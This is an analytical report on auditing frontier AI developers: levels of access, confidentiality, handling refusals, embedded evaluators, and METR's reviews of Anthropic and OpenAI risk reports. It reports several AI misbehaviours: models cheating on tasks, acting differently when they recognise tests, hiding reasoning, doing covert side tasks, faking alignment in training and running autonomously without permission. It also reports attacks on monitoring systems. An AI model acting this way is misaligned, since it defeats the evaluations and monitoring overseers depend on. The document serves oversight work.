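An auditor with a fair contract and no conflicts of interest can still learn very little if the developer only lets it use the product as a customer would. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. With grey-box access, it also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to different possible words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and the calculations it makes with them. Casper and his co-authors also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

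Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, but a few have since had much more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

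METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation highly robust against security measures. An evaluator with only public API access could not have reached this conclusion, because it depended on the companies' internal monitoring as well as on the models.

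### What each kind of access can establish

The table applies five kinds of access to the invented coding agent.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the agent deletes files or leaks passwords in the auditor's own tests | Whether the model held back or a filter stopped it |
| Internal signals, such as chains of thought | Whether the agent considered deleting a file, or guessed that it was in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
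| Model weights | Whether a little retraining removes the agent's caution | How the developer uses and monitors the agent |
| Training and deployment records | Which build produced each transcript, and whether the developer trained the agent on its own tests | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Interviews with staff | Who objected to a release, and which records to ask for | Whether people remember correctly |

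Queries are a weak way to rule out rare failures. If the agent deletes a file without asking with probability *p* in each test, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests*

An auditor that runs 1,000 tests of an AI agent and sees it delete no files can say with 95% confidence only that the agent deletes files in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 tasks. If customers gave the agent 100,000 similar tasks a week, it could still delete files up to about 300 times. The auditor could run more tests, but it would often learn more by seeing how the safeguard against deletions works and looking for cases the safeguard doesn't cover.

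Krywko describes Transluce's finding that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. This is a good reason for in-house and outside testers to run some identical tests and compare the results.

An auditor who reads a model's chains of thought also needs to know how the developer trained the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. Part of that argument was that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down, particularly if training had put pressure on what it wrote. METR asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been, because the transcripts alone could not show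 it.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can run stronger tests. It can retrain the model briefly to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden, or use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. Casper and his co-authors explain that the auditor doesn't need its own copy, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's methods there. For the coding agent, the auditor could probably do without the weights, because most of the claims that customers care about concern what the agent does with their files, and the auditor can check those with queries and records.

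Records of real use are harder to replace. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce was less convinced, because random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both may be right. The developer's own engineers already use the coding agent, and auditors could use their logs to find out how often it has deleted their files, but not to predict what the preview version will do once it has wider access to customers' systems.

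Chiodo thinks data matters less than people. He says an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members understands. That is probably too strict for an eight-week audit, where one good engineer might cover several roles. But an auditor who has never trained an agent won't know what to ask the person who trained the one being audited. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

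### Keeping both sides' secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share with outside auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator also becomes a more attractive target as it holds secrets from more developers.

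Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers, and let hired hackers attack their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing one of the usual methods, which is to let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer could set aside a room where nobody can copy files or bring in a phone. Less sensitive material, such as the 5,000 transcripts, could go to the auditor through a secure remote connection, since reading them all in that room would waste much of the eight weeks.

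They also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could work for a large set of customer logs, but the summary might omit the one session that matters. The auditor, rather than the company, should write the AI's instructions and compare a few summaries with the originals, even if it has to do so on site.

Auditors, like developers, have confidential information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some tests private, because a test loses its value once the developer can prepare for it. Yet an auditor that tests a model through the developer's API sends every test question to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to read or keep the questions. A stronger protection would be to run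 a sealed copy of the model on machines that the developer can't log in to during the tests.

This problem is harder for embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and workspace. An evaluator who writes a critical draft on a company-administered laptop has to trust the company not to look. Keeping the draft on the evaluator's own computer solves that but takes confidential information outside the company. The two sides could agree to keep interview notes and drafts in encrypted files that only the evaluator can open, and to have an independent security specialist check how the evaluator stores them.

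### Handling requests and refusals

An outside auditor needs one person who can find documents, arrange interviews and chase late replies. That liaison shouldn't be someone whose work the auditor is checking. At the hypothetical developer, this rules out the model-governance team, which designed the release check, so someone from internal audit would be safer. The auditor should still be able to contact staff directly, and the liaison should report any refused request to the board committee that appointed the auditor.

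The auditor can save time by asking the developer for written statements early. Near the start of its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, then asked for more detail about some of the answers, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems. For the coding agent, the checklist might ask the developer to confirm that the 5,000 transcripts include every run, even those that crashed, and that nobody had trained the agent on the tests. The answers aren't proof, but if the developer has to put someone's name on each one, it will probably check before answering. The auditor also learns which assumptions to test.

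Both sides should keep the same log of requests. For the coding agent, four entries in an invented log might look like this, counting from the first of the auditor's 40 working days:

| Day | Request | Reply | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The build that produced each transcript | Provided on day 6 | The auditor can set aside transcripts from the early build |
| 3 | Test runs that the graders discarded | Refused as irrelevant, then provided on day 15 after the board committee stepped in | The auditor has less time to regrade them and examines a smaller sample |
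| 8 | The code for the filter that hides passwords | One auditor may read it on site | The auditor can confirm how the filter works but can't publish the details |
| 20 | An interview with an engineer who left the project | Refused on legal advice | The auditor reports that it could not check why the engineer left |

The second entry is the most useful. Without a log, the developer would correctly remember providing the discarded runs, while the auditor would correctly remember waiting more than two weeks for them. With the log, the auditor can explain exactly how the delay affected the audit, and the committee can notice if the same team keeps causing delays. The log also protects the developer if an auditor complains about missing evidence it never requested.

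The developer and the auditor should agree on a deadline for replies, perhaps three working days for an existing document and five for anything staff have to prepare. Any request that hasn't been answered by then should be logged as refused.

### Interviewing staff

METR read documents and interviewed key Anthropic employees for its 2025 review. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it, which internal documents may not show. Interviews can reveal disagreements that no longer appear in the final version of a document, or a control that depends on one engineer remembering to run it.

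The auditor should choose whom to interview. If the model-governance team suggests three people, it will probably suggest ones who explain the release check well. The auditor could instead ask for a list of everyone who worked on the coding agent and pick some people for their roles and others at random. Managers, the liaison and the company's lawyers should not attend the interviews. An employee who wants a lawyer or a trusted colleague present should be able to bring one.

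In a small team, a promise of confidentiality may not hide who spoke. If only two engineers worked on the filter that hides passwords, readers can easily guess who criticised it. The auditor should use the interview to find a record, such as a bug report or test result, and base its finding on that where it can. If there is no record, it can ask the employee whether the report may include the point.

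### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded inside the company don't need to make many of these requests, since they can look things up or ask staff directly. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Embedded evaluators were the first step of the plan, because outsiders have little reason to believe in a slowdown they can't observe.

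The evaluators would get ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behaved as intended. Amodei wanted them to examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

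Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information. Krywko adds that, under Amodei's terms, the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

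The work began within weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The team had six people, and Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company they evaluated and who understood how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims during training.

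These terms were a real change from the ones METR had agreed to for a review it published on 20 October. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But until the review appeared, readers had to trust the company not to interfere, and they would never have seen a review that it blocked.

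On 5 November, METR published two pieces of work based on much wider access. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms of METR's engagements had changed as follows.

| Work | What METR saw | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, chains of thought and other non-public information | Each could leave without explanation and approve which non-public facts appeared, but could not block the final report |
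| Anthropic misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic research assessment, 5 November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether it mattered |

In November, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

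The wider access still revealed an estimate that readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the public version, from August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of ...", while in the private version it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

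The public wording was accurate if the estimate was right, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, which matters because companies base safety decisions on such thresholds. In the second piece published that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

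Embedded evaluators remained voluntary in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making them one of five elements of a US law on frontier AI. The White House accord, which OpenAI had signed, does not require them, but OpenAI had let outsiders examine some of its internal systems. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic in the spring and had also found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks seems long enough to find weaknesses in a monitoring system, but it is too short to establish whether a company keeps its promises all year.

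### Would embedded evaluators stay independent?

Chiodo called Amodei's plan "extremely naive". He expects auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even honest auditors may start to find the company's explanations reasonable because they hear them every day.

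Amodei's banking precedent gives the critics some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what its bank supervisors had missed. His 2009 report found that supervisors had often become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

METR faces a similar pressure, even though its staff don't work in the companies' offices. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and METR acknowledged that this affected the pilot in early 2026. It let companies leave silently and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main assessment. Donations don't remove this pressure, though METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

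Evaluators can best answer the critics by publishing enough evidence for others to check their judgement. Cotra (2026) makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay drawing on work at METR. Nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one by the verdict alone. When evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outside scientists can see which evaluators are competent and tough, so a company gains less by choosing a lenient one. Cotra also doubts that auditors can do much "verifying" yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove.

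I find no better answer to capture than this one among the proposals so far, but it fails where the company redacts the evidence.

In November, readers could see METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. One reassuring sign of METR's independence was that it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. But the embedded arrangement was only weeks old, and friendships that could weaken that independence take longer to form.

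A developer can also reduce the risk by rotating evaluators out after a fixed period, perhaps a year. Evaluators who work in the developer's building could gather the evidence and leave its interpretation to colleagues who never work there. For the most important conclusions, a second evaluator from another organisation could read the unredacted report and say whether they agree. Each measure takes time and lets a few more people see confidential information, so these measures make more sense for a permanent team at a frontier developer than for an eight-week audit of one coding agent.

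Chiodo and Edwards also object to the redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has "already lost the game" on safety. That goes too far, because a full account of how a developer protects its model weights would help someone steal them. The 2025 review offers a better approach. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the company's redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organizations. The redactions were small, and METR found them reasonable.

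Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's reason in November, keeping research methods from rivals, fits that description because it could both slow a dangerous race and protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more, and the company may not be sure either.

### OpenAI's dismissals and staff contact with auditors

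Access to staff is of little use to auditors if the staff are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

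The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could still break a rule about sensitive information in those conversations. But even if OpenAI was right about the rule, other employees may conclude that talking to METR could get them fired. They will probably tell auditors less in later interviews.

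A written rule on contact with auditors can't prevent every dispute of this kind, but it can settle the main questions before anyone has to guess:

1. Who may talk to the auditor without asking first. The simplest answer is everyone, on any subject within the audit's scope.
2. What they may share, and how. Staff should know which documents they can send directly and which the auditor must read on site.
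3. What managers may know. Staff should not have to report that they spoke to the auditor or what they said.
4. How the company treats honest mistakes. Sending the right document to the auditor through the wrong channel is much less serious than leaking it to a competitor, and the rule should list different consequences.
5. Who investigates a suspected breach. It should be someone outside the employee's chain of management who reports to the board committee.
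6. When the auditor hears about it. The company should tell the auditor before it disciplines anyone for contact with the audit, unless the law prevents this.

The company should show the rule to the auditor and all staff before the first interview. It should also name someone they can ask when they are unsure, and record the answers. An employee who followed that advice would then have a defence, and a company that dismissed someone for ignoring it could show what they had been told.

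Suppose an engineer working on the invented coding agent thinks the graders have been too generous, and emails 20 transcripts to the auditor from a personal account because the secure system is down. Under this rule, the engineer was free to raise the concern and share the transcripts, but used the wrong channel. The company can ask the auditor to delete the email and can resend the transcripts through the proper channel. It would have no grounds to dismiss the engineer, and the auditor would still have the 20 transcripts to regrade.

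## When outside auditors can rely on in-house work

Once the auditor in the invented example has the 5,000 transcripts, it has to decide how much of its own work they can replace. Auditors call this reliance. It appeals to both sides because the auditor could not reread everything in eight weeks and the developer has already paid for the grading. But if the grading is bad, an auditor that relies on it repeats the developer's mistakes under its own name, and customers may believe those mistakes more readily from an auditor than from the developer.

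Financial auditors have had rules for decades on when they can rely on a company's in-house work. AI auditors have very few such rules, but the accounting rules apply fairly well to AI audits because they mostly concern who did the work and how, rather than its subject.

### The test in financial auditing

ISA 610 (revised in 2013), the international standard on using internal auditors' work, allows an external auditor to use that work only if the internal audit function is objective, is competent, and follows a systematic and disciplined method that includes quality control. Objectivity depends largely on whether the function's place in the company protects it from pressure. Even when all three conditions are met, the external auditor may choose not to use the work.

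The US standard for audits of listed companies, AS 2605, also starts with competence and objectivity. The auditor must assess the quality of any work it uses, but the standard doesn't make a disciplined method a separate condition.

External auditors can use internal audit work that passes the test, but ISA 610 requires them to do more themselves when the work takes more judgement, the risk of a serious error is higher, or the internal auditors are less objective or less competent. For example, an external auditor might accept internal audit's check that invoices match payments, but would do most of the work on whether a bank has valued its riskiest loans correctly.

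The external auditor must then redo some of the work it plans to use, which is called reperformance. AS 2605 lets it examine either some of the same items or similar items that the internal auditors did not. Re-examining the same items can reveal careless checking, and examining new ones can also reveal that the internal auditors picked easy items, deliberately or not.

Under both standards, the external auditor must make the important judgements itself, such as how large the risks are, whether there has been enough testing, and whether management's estimates are reasonable. It can't share responsibility for its opinion with the internal auditors. For the coding agent, the external auditor has to decide how serious an unrequested deletion is, whether 1,000 tests are enough, whether the agent meets the criteria, and how far to trust the in-house team.

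### Direct assistance and the internal auditors' own standard

Internal auditors can also work under the external auditor's supervision, which is called direct assistance. Under ISA 610, the company must first agree in writing to let them follow the external auditor's instructions without interference. The internal auditors must agree to keep certain matters confidential and to report any threat to their objectivity. They can't make significant judgements or check work they have been involved in, and the external auditor must trace some of their results back to the original evidence.

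The United Kingdom's version of the standard bans direct assistance in audits, while the United States allows it. The ban is understandable, because a reader who notices the word "independent" probably doesn't expect the company's own employees to have done part of the audit.

Direct assistance could be useful in an AI audit when an outside auditor can't safely operate a system alone. Someone from the hypothetical developer's internal audit team could run the outside auditor's private tests inside the company's network while the auditor watches and keeps the raw output. No one who built the agent or graded the original transcripts should run these tests. The auditor's report should mention the help.

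Internal auditors have their own rule on reliance, in Standard 9.5 of the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). If the head of internal audit relies on someone else's work, they must document the reasons and remain responsible for internal audit's conclusions. So the developer's internal audit team couldn't simply accept the model-governance team's or the external auditor's word that the release check works. If the checkers won't coordinate, the head of internal audit must raise this with senior management and, if necessary, the board.

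### Applying the test to AI evidence

The 5,000 transcripts may not meet the first condition, because the model-governance team that produced them also designed the release check and so has a stake in the results. Under ISA 610, staff with management or operational duties outside internal audit would not normally count as internal auditors. A strict external auditor would treat the transcripts as company records and use them as evidence only after testing them, as it would a sales ledger.

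US rules for auditing a company's financial controls are more flexible. They let the outside auditor use work by staff other than internal auditors, but less of it if those staff are less competent or less objective. This approach is probably better for AI, because few developers have internal auditors who can grade an agent's behaviour. If outside auditors refused all other in-house work, they would have to repeat tests they don't have time for.

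| Condition | What would support relying on the transcripts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | The graders report to someone who doesn't run the launch, and can report a bad result to the board | Their bonuses depend on the release date, or they helped to build the safeguard under test |
| Competence | The graders score well on transcripts whose correct grades are already known | They mark a destructive command as harmless because they don't recognise it |
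| Disciplined method | The team wrote the scoring guide before testing, kept every run and had a second person check some grades | The team changed the guide after seeing the results, or discarded runs without recording why |
| Reperformance | The auditor's grades match on a random sample | The auditor finds mistakes, or can't obtain the original files |

An auditor should also ask whether people or AI models did the grading. Developers often use an AI model to grade another model's behaviour, because people are too slow. An AI grader has no financial stake in the result, but it may share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if the same company trained both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, recommends using several different models for important AI reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements.

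The condition that the method be disciplined is the hardest to carry over from financial auditing to AI. Accountants broadly agree on how to check an invoice. But as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. A team could therefore follow its written procedure exactly and still measure the wrong thing. This is less of a problem for the claim that the coding agent asks before deleting a file, because anyone can check the transcript to see whether it asked.

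Auditors should also rely on AI evidence only for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

### Does reliance save money or harm quality?

*A Summary of Research on External Auditor Reliance on the Internal Audit Function* (2013), by Bame-Aldred, Brandon and colleagues, is the best starting point for the accounting evidence. In the research they review, external auditors generally rely more on internal auditors who seem competent and objective, and less where the risk is high, which is roughly what the standards require. Researchers have learned much more about how auditors make this decision than about whether relying on internal auditors makes audits worse.

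Evidence on whether relying on in-house work saves money is mixed. In 2001, Felix, Gramling and Maletta surveyed internal and external auditors of large US companies and found lower audit fees where internal audit contributed more to the external audit. But in a 2006 Australian study, Goodwin-Stewart and Kent found that companies that used internal audit more also paid higher external audit fees. One plausible explanation is that companies that care about checking, or have more to check, buy more of both. The two studies measured different things, and neither was an experiment.

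Companies can lose any saving if external auditors doubt their internal auditors' objectivity. Some companies use internal audit to train future managers, who may soon work for the people they are auditing. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues found in 2011 that these companies paid higher external audit fees, and that external auditors considered such staff less objective but no less competent. An AI developer that moves its best testers into product teams after a year could have the same problem.

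The evidence that reliance harms audit quality comes mainly from inspections. In 2012, the US audit regulator reported on 309 audits it had inspected in 2010. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's financial controls. One of the most common faults was doing too little to check other people's work before using it. The regulator doesn't choose audits to inspect at random, so 15% may not be typical. The finding also doesn't show that reliance itself is harmful, because these auditors had done too little of the checking that is supposed to make it safe.

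Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI audits. The saving could be larger than in accounting, since rerunning an AI agent's tests can take a lot of computing power. The harm could be larger too, because one undetected flaw would reach every customer.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when outsiders rely on in-house checks of a dangerous product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. Boeing paid and managed the employees who represented the FAA there. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

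The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds and move the plane's tail much further. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

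According to the 2020 final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four delegated employees who represented the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

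By ISA 610's criteria, these employees were probably competent, and they followed a detailed procedure. But their objectivity was weak, and the FAA relied on them for a new feature that could bring down a plane when it should have done more of the work itself. It also failed to reconsider that reliance when the feature changed. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by relying on tests of the coding agent's deletion safeguard without learning that the builders had later let the agent delete whole folders.

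The crashes aren't a good argument for ending delegation. They had other causes, including design choices and what Boeing told pilots, and a regulator that checked every routine part itself would have less time for the dangerous ones. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020, but it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, banned companies from interfering with them, and restricted delegation of critical new design features until the FAA has reviewed them. The last restriction seems the most useful for AI, because it would make the outside auditor examine anything new and dangerous before trusting anyone else's tests of it.

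A related dispute has started in banking, where risk managers warn that US authorities are using banks' own auditors in place of government supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. They are the fullest public record of an outsider deciding how far to trust an AI developer's evidence. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no fee, but companies give it free use of their models.

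In these reviews, Anthropic made the argument and METR judged whether the evidence supported it. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out with both METR's review and an internal review by two Anthropic employees. For the later Claude Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic privately gave METR a draft of its internal review. An outside auditor can learn a lot from what in-house critics found, but would be wise to form its own view first.

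The Opus 4.6 review began on 11 February 2026. Anthropic shared the whole report, including five passages that it planned to redact, and METR could question staff in a joint chat channel. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR published its review on 12 March. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

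Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether any of the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. METR asked about missing data and learned in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff had looked over those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. METR was right to ask, because tasks that a scan fails on may be unusual in other ways too.

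In another answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had seemed better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but Anthropic said the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Any auditor who finds a mistake in a sample should likewise treat it as evidence about the work they didn't check.

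METR's main disagreements were about evidence. It thought the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that the report gave little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR had also found 19 runs of its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

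After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review and published both versions. The revisions changed the written argument, and a company can resolve such issues by explaining a claim better or withdrawing it, without making the model any safer.

### A survey that METR would not rely on

In its next review, published in May 2026, METR rejected a piece of Anthropic's in-house evidence but accepted the conclusion it was meant to support. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

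The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to almost 50%.

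Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. People may also find it harder to predict danger in a conversation than on a form.

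Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In the version of its review that allowed for Anthropic's expected correction, METR dropped this issue but kept its criticisms of the survey. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original review, which describes the risk report as METR received it.

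METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. When an auditor can't rely on in-house evidence, it should likewise set that evidence aside and check whether anything else supports the claim.

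In both of its reviews of Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the model having been in public use for a while. The coding agent's auditor cannot do this, because it has to report before the agent goes on sale. An auditor without that evidence has to do more of its own testing or give a weaker conclusion.

Auditors with better access still have to make this kind of judgement. METR had wider access by November 2026, but found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to weigh it.

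### METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight testing

METR did a narrower review for OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and train it further, and OpenAI would not be able to take it back. OpenAI therefore trained copies of the model to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve.

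METR and other outside reviewers examined the method. According to METR (2025), OpenAI gave them a draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on an earlier model, then met with them to answer questions. Suggestions were in scope only if they would improve the testing, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI did not ask whether releasing the model was a good idea.

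METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table of results adds up to eight. This small difference shows why both sides should agree on what "adopted" means. One urgent recommendation was to run more checks on a biology test called ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected one.

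METR and OpenAI didn't settle their most important disagreement, which was over criteria. METR wanted to know what results would make OpenAI classify a model as having "High" capability, the level that matters under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI first said it made a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

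OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the testing and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after the extra training. Outsiders can use METR's review as evidence that the testing improved, but not to check the conclusion, because nobody outside OpenAI could compare the results with the threshold. The auditor of the coding agent can avoid this problem by relying on a pass or fail grade only after seeing the rule that determines it.

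METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published version. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, as companies normally do, but in an audit the differences between drafts can be useful evidence of what the company changed after outsiders complained.

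### The pymetrics audit

In another case, the auditors went further and examined the company's software themselves. Pymetrics sold a tool that screened job applicants using online games. The company built a model for each employer from the game results of that employer's successful employees, and tested the model for bias before use. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how researchers from Northeastern University audited the tool with the company's cooperation.

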